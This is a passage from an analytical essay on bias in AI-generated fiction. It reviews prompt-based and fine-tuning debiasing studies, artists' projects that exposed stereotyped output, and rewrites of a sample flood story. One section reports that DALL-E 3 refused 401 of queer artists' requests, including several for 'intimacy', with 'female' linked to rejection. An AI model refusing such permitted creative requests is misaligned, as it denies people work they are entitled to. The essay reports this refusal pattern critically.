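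However, relaxing restrictions on wicked characters could bring stereotypes back. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (Kumar, Gautam and Chadha, 2026) analysed 23,400 stories from six models given a personality to adopt. Stories were more gender-stereotyped when the personality included "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness) than when it had socially desirable ones, though this varied by model and language. A developer who relaxed the restrictions to get better villains would also have to check the stories for stereotypes.

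### Asking for balance

A user who can't retrain a model can still change the request. In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked three models for 24 stories at once about professionals in each of 25 fields. The ordinary request specified only that each character have a gender and an ethnicity. A second called for "an equal and balanced proportion" of both, and a third added the model's own explanation of the skew in its earlier stories. The table shows how many fields had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

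| Model | Ordinary request | Request for balance | Balance plus explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

A plain request for balance worked well for Llama and fairly well for Claude. But exact equality is a strange standard, because a fair coin deciding each character's gender would split only about 16% of batches 12 to 12, or 4 of the 25 fields. Even the ordinary requests produced equal splits more often than that, presumably because a model that writes 24 stories in one answer can take account of the characters it has already used. Some of the imbalance that the method removes is therefore smaller than chance alone would produce.

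Someone who asks for one story gets no such help. The model has no earlier characters to balance against, and a request for equal proportions makes no sense for a story with one hero. The user can specify the hero's gender, but has to think of doing so.

Requests also work better for some biases than for others. Seth and colleagues repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for more diversity in caste and religion, with limited and inconsistent results. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* reports that neither telling a model what to avoid nor raising the temperature made plots much more varied. It seems easier to change a character's gender by asking than to get a different kind of story.

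### Revising a draft

Dimgba and colleagues' method uses the model's own explanations to make the request a kind of revision. The researchers counted the characters in the first batch of stories, told the model the result and asked why it had come out that way. Claude's answer for management jobs cited Western media and business stories. Llama suggested that it might have been correcting a historical imbalance by using fewer white characters. The researchers then included the explanation in a new request, and the model wrote new stories instead of editing the old ones.

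For gender alone, the explanation worked better than the plain request only with Claude. The results were better for combinations of gender and ethnicity, such as African women or European men. With the plain request, the most common combination in Claude's stories appeared 1.8 times as often as the target, and the least common appeared half as often. With the explanation, the range narrowed to between 0.7 and 1.3 times the target. The range hardly changed for GPT-4 Turbo.

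Much of the improvement may have come from the wording of the request rather than the explanation. The request that included the explanation also asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which the plain request didn't, and Dimgba and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately. A model's explanation is also just more generated text, and a model can't look through its training data to find out why it wrote something. Dimgba and colleagues accept that the explanations don't reveal humanlike reasoning.

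The researchers report no loss of quality, but their test could hardly have detected one. Most of the stories were one to three sentences long. They rated 1,200 of the stories for coherence and for following the prompt, and the average on both was the maximum of 5, so the ratings can't show whether one set of stories is better than another.

One noticeable change was in the words used for Asian and Pacific Islander characters. In Claude's original stories, common words included "explained" and "patient". In the new ones, they included "implemented", "optimized" and "led". The researchers welcome this as a shift towards agency, but there is nothing wrong with describing a teacher as patient, and the new words make the descriptions sound more like job applications.

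*Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) describes a lighter kind of revision, which corrects selected parts of a story as the model writes it and aims to leave the rest alone. The paper also notes that debiasing methods often depend on their setting and may fail when the prompts change, which is a serious problem for a program that has to handle whatever families ask for.

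Any method that examines one story at a time also misses patterns across stories. If a program tried to correct a skew by rewriting every story about a girl in a garden, none of its stories would show a girl tending a garden, and the correction would narrow fiction in the way that critics fear.

### Balancing the collection

A target for the whole collection avoids this, because it applies to proportions and not to any particular story. Suppose a tenth of the characters are foreigners. If nationality has no connection with a character's role, about a tenth of the villains will be foreigners too. The developer doesn't have to remove or soften any of those foreign villains. A spiteful grandmother can also stay, as long as grandmothers aren't always spiteful or always kind.

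*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a model so that its answers to repeated requests match target proportions. In tests on "day in the life" stories about people in various jobs, this method was better than the alternatives at controlling how positive the stories were, but none of the methods clearly succeeded at controlling gender. The researchers suggest that a model's associations between jobs and gender become harder to override as the text gets longer.

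A simpler way is to have the program pick a character's gender at random when a request leaves it open, then add it to the prompt. This works for a single story and needs no retraining. Models mostly follow such instructions. In Gadhia and colleagues' narratives with a stated gender, a classifier guessed that gender from the text 90.5% of the time, and some of the mismatches may be the classifier's errors.

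This would correct the count of heroes and heroines but not how they are described, since the stated gender can still influence what the model writes. Stating the gender might even add a difference between stories about men and stories about women. In the same study, post-training increased variety more in narratives about men than in those about women, but only when the prompt stated the gender.

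The program could instead have the model plan the plot with characters called only "the captain", "the thief" and "the helper", then draw their genders, ages and nationalities at random. A character's identity then couldn't affect who leads, who steals or who gets the blame. The final wording could still introduce stereotypes, so a developer would need to compare descriptions as well as roles. No published study has tested this on full-length stories and asked readers whether they enjoyed them as much.

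Someone also has to choose what proportion of characters should come from each group. Dimgba and colleagues wanted half the characters to be women and a quarter to come from each of four broad ethnic groups, whatever the job. Others compare stories with the workforce, which would keep most fictional carpenters male. Workforce and census figures don't apply to bedtime stories about bears, and an even split there is hard to object to. In a story set in a particular time and place, an even split can be absurd. Mickel and colleagues recall that Google apologised after Gemini was asked for a portrait of an American Founding Father and produced images of people who appeared to be Black, Asian or Indigenous. They suggest that an attempt to correct representation may have ignored the context.

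A balanced total can also hide differences between the stories girls and boys hear. Eloundou and colleagues mention that a chatbot might match the hero's gender to the user's. If a generator did this for equal numbers of girls and boys, half of its heroes would be female, but no boy would ever hear about a heroine. The target has to hold for each child's stories as well. If each hero's gender is chosen independently with even odds, a child who hears one story a night has less than a 1% chance of going a week without a heroine.

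These methods suit stories whose plot doesn't depend on a character's identity. A program that fixes the plot before drawing the gender can't write a story about a girl whose village forbids her to ride to the mountain because she is a girl, and one that swaps the gender afterwards ruins it. Many stories that attack a stereotype are of this kind, and an audit that counts roles would record this one as another girl kept at home. A developer could limit the random draw to stories where the request leaves identity open and the plot doesn't depend on it. Telling the two kinds of story apart takes judgement, and a program that gets it wrong will either spoil good stories or let a stereotype through.

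## What creative work with biased output achieves

Supporters of working with bias would leave that judgement to artists, writers and readers. Whether anything good comes of it is partly a question of fact, and enough people have now tried it to check. Four tests seem fair:

1. Does the maker see a bias that was hidden before?
2. Does the audience understand the work as criticism?
3. Does the generator change, or the data it learns from?
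4. Who does the labour, and what do they get for it?

The design-course projects and the hundred-story anthology can't settle the second or third, because neither included an audience's response or a change to the generator. Other projects offer more evidence. Four of them deal with stories: a London play, a collection of science fiction, a text game and a talking family memoir. A series of workshops in India dealt with images and video, and a group of queer artists worked mostly with images but also wrote some poems. The image projects are weaker evidence about fiction, because a single picture shows how a character looks but rarely which character solves the problem in a story.

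### What the makers learned

In *Unreliable Narrator*, Jackson and Courneya (2023) describe *Algowritten I*, a collection that they and other volunteers wrote with GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2020. The group met online every fortnight to discuss the stories and comment in the margins. They later invited visitors at an online festival to comment too.

For one story, Jackson gave the model the opening of a chapter from *Babel-17*, a novel by Samuel Delany with queer characters and relationships. The model wrote Delany himself into the story and quickly paired him with the queer protagonist in a heterosexual romance. One reader complained that whenever a man and a woman share a scene, "they have to be in love". Starting from a known book is a good way to find a bias, because anyone who has read *Babel-17* can see what the model left out.

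In another story, *Undercroft AI*, most of which the model wrote, a murderous man threatens a woman. Readers found it sexist, but Courneya couldn't tell whether the model had added the sexism or had correctly imitated thrillers. Having people continue the same opening could help show which. If they put a woman in danger as often as the model does, the model is probably following the genre.

Genre causes the same difficulty in AI Dungeon, a game in which the player types what happens next and a language model continues the story. The player starts by choosing a genre, which brings stock roles with it, so a fantasy adventure may include a male rescuer and a helpless woman even if the player didn't ask for them. The player can push back by giving the woman a sword. The game sometimes accepts the change, but it sometimes soon returns to the old roles. Mixing genres can break up the stock plot,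 but it also makes the story more likely to become incoherent. It isn't clear how often ordinary players notice a stereotype, let alone correct it.

Jackson and Courneya next built Stepford, an app that used GPT-3 to pick out a sexist line in a passage and explain the choice in a judgemental tone. Eight people tested it in pairs. They disagreed with many of its choices, but disputing them led the testers to examine their own biases, and one said the app opened up discussions "that can be uncomfortable". Others worried that such a tool could get authors "cancelled" or sanitise history. At a separate demonstration, people pointed out that women have reclaimed some sexist insults in their own work, and the app might still flag them.

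Jackson and Courneya recommend this approach for teaching creative students, especially marginalised ones, whose stories a generator may pull back towards familiar plots. They call it reparative, meaning that people use the technology to repair an injustice instead of trying to build a neutral system. But they don't report a classroom trial, and nobody measured whether the eight testers later wrote differently. Stepford also reviewed passages by human authors, so the discussion didn't require a biased generator. A trial could give one class AI stories and Stepford, and another class published stories to discuss. Readers who didn't know which class each student was in could then look for stereotypes in the students' next drafts.

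*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest account of artists at work. The researchers gave 13 queer artists in the United States, including poets, painters, sculptors and a fan-fiction writer, unlimited use of GPT-4 and of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. For five weeks the artists met online to discuss what had happened, often with slides they had made. The researchers also recorded every prompt.

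One artist gave DALL-E 3 the prompt "intimacy" 24 times. It refused five times, and none of the 19 pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple. He laid the pictures over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest, leaving gaps for the refusals. Another artist asked GPT-4 for queer poetry and got lines about hidden love. She asked for a version with no shame, but she still heard shame in it.

Most of these artists seem to have come to test or break the models, so the bias hardly surprised them, but some still learned something. One said they hadn't considered that such programs could reinforce the dominant culture, and found the idea frightening. Another saw that most of her pictures of police officers showed women of colour, and thought these women were being used to make policing look legitimate. An audit that counted women of colour would probably have recorded those pictures as an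 improvement.

Taylor and colleagues also looked for patterns in the refusals. DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 requests. "Female" was among the 40 words most strongly associated with rejection, and "male" among the 40 most strongly associated with acceptance. This fits the artists' complaint that pictures of women were harder to get. But 1,499 of the requests used wording that appeared more than once, so one person's repeated attempts at the same picture could have had a large effect on a word's score.

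### What an audience sees

In August 2021 the Young Vic theatre in London staged *AI*, a play its company developed with GPT-3 over three nights. The director, Jennifer Tang, and the writers Chinonyerem Odimba and Nina Segal prompted the model in front of the audience, and three actors performed lines they had never seen.

TIME reported that during rehearsals GPT-3 kept casting Waleed Akhtar, a Middle Eastern actor, as a terrorist, a rapist or a man with a backpack full of explosives. The company chose not to hide this, and the theatre warned audiences to expect racism, sexism and homophobia. Odimba said the output "shows us our own underbelly".

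The audience saw GPT-3's words projected above the stage, but the company shaped the material. It designed many of the prompts. On the second night, Tang sifted through the previous night's text for anything worth keeping, according to TechRadar's *I went to a play written by AI*. The reporter for BBC's *Tech Tent* found much of the dialogue banal and thought the real creativity came from Tang and her team.

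In *A.I. @ The Young Vic Review*, Monteith describes a standout moment when Akhtar gave his name and GPT-3 immediately made him the villain. Tang then reminded the audience that the program has no opinions and works from what is on the internet. Monteith accepted this explanation and concluded that the program "behaves as we have taught it to". The explanation fits the GPT-3 of 2021 better than today's chatbots, whose behaviour also depends heavily on post-training.

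In *Write us a new play, Hal!*, the AI researcher Felix gave the show four stars but was less impressed by one part: "Waleed as a terrorist, groundbreaking(!)". Felix already knew that models pick up such biases, and wanted the company to explore how people could "subvert, reinvent, and reclaim these stories". The criticism is fair, because showing a stereotype tells little to someone who already recognises it. The company could have had Waleed Akhtar answer the script or rewrite his part.

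The reviewers understood that the play showed the stereotypes in order to criticize them. Their understanding is weak evidence about audiences in general, because they had come to interpret the play and the director was there to explain it.

The same scene might be harder to stage now. According to *Decoding the Black Box* (2025), it may be much harder than before to get openly racist text from a model, but just as easy or easier to get neutral or flattering stereotypes. If a model always cast Akhtar as a wise and hospitable shopkeeper, fewer people would gasp, and Tang would have to explain more.

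A story can also lose its explanation when somebody shares it. In early 2025 the filmmakers Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen made an AI video in which Gaza has become a gaudy Trump resort. Avital told reporters it was meant as satire. After Donald Trump posted it, Avital complained that "there was no context" and that nobody had asked permission, The Independent reported. Vromen had earlier posted the video on Instagram but removed it after about three hours because some brands didn't understand the context, according to NBC Boston. The video wasn't about a generator's bias, but a biased story that an artist displays as a warning could also be shared without its explanation.

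The usual reply is that people have always quoted satire out of context, and artists can't stop working because of it. That's true, but in some works the criticism is visible without an explanation. The gaps in the "intimacy" collage are part of the picture, so they remain wherever it is shared. But a transcript of Akhtar's scenes would read as another play about a terrorist called Waleed unless someone attached Tang's explanation.

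### Whether the generator changes

The play did not change GPT-3, because a generator changes only when somebody trains it or alters its data. Artists' complaints may reach developers over time, but Mirowski and colleagues found that writers who tried Fabula in 2026 still got stereotyped characters.

*Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes a collaboration of the same name between the software company Gooey.AI and Goethe-Institut India, a German cultural institute. The project began in March 2025 and involved more than 200 participants and 24 organisations across nine workshops. Artists collected images, used them to fine-tune an image generator, and compared the results with those of ordinary models, making more than 1,600 attempts.

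They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers. For a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the addition could be two strips of 1,000 by 8 numbers, which the program multiplies together to adjust the whole table. Training then sets 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so a group with a few pictures and no engineers can train one.

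When participants asked ordinary models for Mughal miniatures, a tradition of small, detailed court paintings, they often got a generic Indian palace with symmetrical walls and rich clothes. Participants later produced miniatures of women riding bicycles and protesting in New Delhi. Prasad and colleagues, who organised the work, judged that the fine-tuned models captured more of the local context, but they didn't have outsiders compare the pictures blind.

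The project therefore changed a generator, but only for people who load the addition, and everyone else still gets the palace. Participants often mentioned the limits of building on commercial models whose training data they couldn't inspect.

The artist Stephanie Dinkins made her own training data for an AI storyteller. *Not the Only One* is a talking memoir based on interviews with three women in her family. Dinkins explains in Scientific American's *She asked a robot about race. The answer scared her* that she needed a larger body of language to supplement the interviews, but struggled to find any that didn't feel violent. In film dialogue, for example, Black characters were often servants or supportive friends. She eventually made a dataset of 40,000 lines herself.

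Dinkins calls the result "very wonky". It sometimes answers correctly and sometimes says something unrelated. Her 40,000 lines of text contain about 400,000 words if a line averages ten words. TIME puts GPT-3's training text at hundreds of billions of words, at least 500,000 times as many. Dinkins prefers the wonky version to putting her family's history on top of "historic cruelty", though a family that wants a coherent bedtime story might not share that preference.

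Her more recent work is meant to influence other people's models. In a yellow shipping container in Brooklyn, visitors told stories that a program turned into pictures. Stony Brook University's *If We Don't, Who Will?* (2025) quotes her as saying that almost any prompt returns a white person unless she works hard on it. She and her colleagues have begun turning the collected stories into an open dataset that developers could use, so any effect on other generators is still only hoped for.

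Artists' work with biased output has occasionally preceded a much bigger change. In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford released *ImageNet Roulette*, a program that labelled people's photographs using categories from ImageNet, a widely used image collection. Shortly after it went viral, ImageNet's creators announced plans to remove 600,000 pictures of people, more than half of those in the collection, Smithsonian Magazine reported. The timing suggests that the artwork helped but doesn't prove it. The program also labelled photographs rather than generating stories, and its critics knew which collection was responsible, whereas writers who find a stereotype in a chatbot's story can rarely identify the texts behind it.

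### Who does the repair

This work takes time, and it is often done by the people whom the generator stereotypes. The 13 queer artists received $15 for each session and $5 for each preparation task, so each could earn at most $100 over five weeks. They typed an average of about 225 prompts each. The artist who made the "intimacy" collage complained of having "to work to adjust the prompts to be seen", which a straight couple wouldn't need to do.

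In other projects the terms are less clear. Volunteers wrote and annotated *Algowritten I*. The manifesto behind Beyond Bias calls for fair compensation, but Prasad and colleagues don't say whether the workshops paid anyone. They did let participants at one workshop decide whether their data could be used to train future models. At the Young Vic, Akhtar had to stand on stage while a program made him a villain, and TIME quotes the director and both writers but not him.

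One answer to this objection is that the people affected are best placed to spot what is wrong. Developers unfamiliar with Mughal miniatures, for example, might have been pleased with the palace. Dinkins also accepts that companies are exploiting people's data, but argues that if communities don't describe themselves, systems will use outsiders' definitions of them. More Art, which presented the Brooklyn work, tells contributors that it removes identifying details from their stories. It says the aim is to rethink the systems with the community's consent, not to fix them by adding "diverse voices".

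This is a good reason to ask people for their knowledge, but not to ask for it free. A company could pay them to find the stereotypes and have its own staff do the repairs. The company would also have to let people refuse. Taylor and colleagues point out that some communities may not want anyone to build a generator for them at all.

### One draft, three rewrites

The invented flood story shows what a writer can do with a stereotyped draft. In it, Tomas saves the village, Mira stays to cook and forgets to bar the gate, and the villagers drive out a pedlar. A writer could first **expose** the assumptions without changing any of these events:

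> Afterwards they said that Tomas had saved them and Mira had forgotten the gate. They had left her alone with forty suppers to cook, a river to watch and a bar that took two men to lift. Nobody could say what the pedlar had done, though they remembered his coat.

The blame now comes from the villagers, and the reader can see how little evidence they have. A writer can look for other biased passages by changing one detail at a time and checking whether the sentence still sounds natural, for example by asking whether anyone would have said that the captain forgot the gate. But Mira still spends the flood in the kitchen, and the pedlar still doesn't speak. The new ending also works only if the reader doubts the villagers.

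The writer could instead **invert** the roles:

> Mira, the miller's clever daughter, rode to the mountain with her aunt and the old captain. Her pretty, soft-voiced brother Tomas stayed behind to cook. He forgot to bar the gate. Mira galloped home, dug a channel and saved the village, and the villagers made her headwoman. Neighbours had seen a ragged pedlar near the gate, so they drove him out.

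A girl now rides, digs and wins the reward. The phrase "pretty, soft-voiced" also stands out more when it describes Tomas, which may make a reader wonder why it seemed ordinary for Mira. But the character who cooks is still the fool, and the story still describes the pedlar's fate in the same words.

A writer using a story generator could ask for less one-sided characters. In the children's stories that Masoudian and colleagues generated, traits stereotypically linked to men increased bias, but combining them with traits linked to women could offset the increase. A better balance of traits still wouldn't determine which character makes a mistake in the plot, such as leaving a gate open.

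The third rewrite **retells** the flood from the pedlar's perspective:

> I saw the water before they did, because I sleep beside it. I shouted at the gate until the miller's girl came out with flour on her arms. We had the bar halfway across when the post broke. She told them so. Her brother dug a good channel, I'll give him that. By morning they needed somebody to have done it, and I had no door to shut.

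This changes the most. The pedlar has a reason to be near the gate, he knows the river better than the villagers do, and Mira turns out to have acted and told the truth. It also brings new problems. The reader hears Mira's defence only from a man, Tomas is still the hero, and the poor outsider who sees what others miss is also a stock character. A writer who has never slept outdoors could easily get him wrong. The reader also has only the pedlar's word for any of it. Some readers will enjoy that, and others will side with the villagers because of it.

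The first and third versions would keep most of their criticism if someone shared them alone, because the criticism is in the story itself. The inversion depends more on the reader knowing the usual pattern. None of the three changes the generator, so the next person who asks for a story about a flood may also get one that puts a character like Mira in a kitchen.

### Whether the bias was needed

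A writer could make the same three changes to a story from an old book of fairy tales. None of these projects compared a biased generator with a more varied one, so they can't show that the bias was needed.

The queer artists offer the nearest thing to a comparison, since some had used older image generators. One missed an earlier DALL-E for "how messed up and mushy some things came out". Another used GPT-4 to write increasingly elaborate prompts asking DALL-E 3 for ugly, lopsided pictures, and still couldn't get them. They missed the strangeness. When two of the artists asked for "a queer person", they got mostly young, thin people covered in rainbows, which neither found useful except as something to complain about.

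A bias in style did help some of the others. DALL-E 3's preference for clear, glossy pictures suited a crochet artist who needed reference images of minotaurs and knights, and GPT-4's conventional prose was good for cover letters. This is evidence that a bias can be useful, but the people it helped wanted something conventional.

Supporters can reply that criticism of bias needs biased output. If the generator had shown all kinds of couples and refused nothing, the "intimacy" collage would have had no gaps, and if the model had given Akhtar varied roles, Tang would have had nothing to explain. Both works used the bias as material because it documented a fault, but a record of the fault would have served as well as leaving it in a program that families use. Taylor and colleagues ask developers to keep older models running for artists who still want them. A developer who did so could correct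 the current generator without taking that material away.
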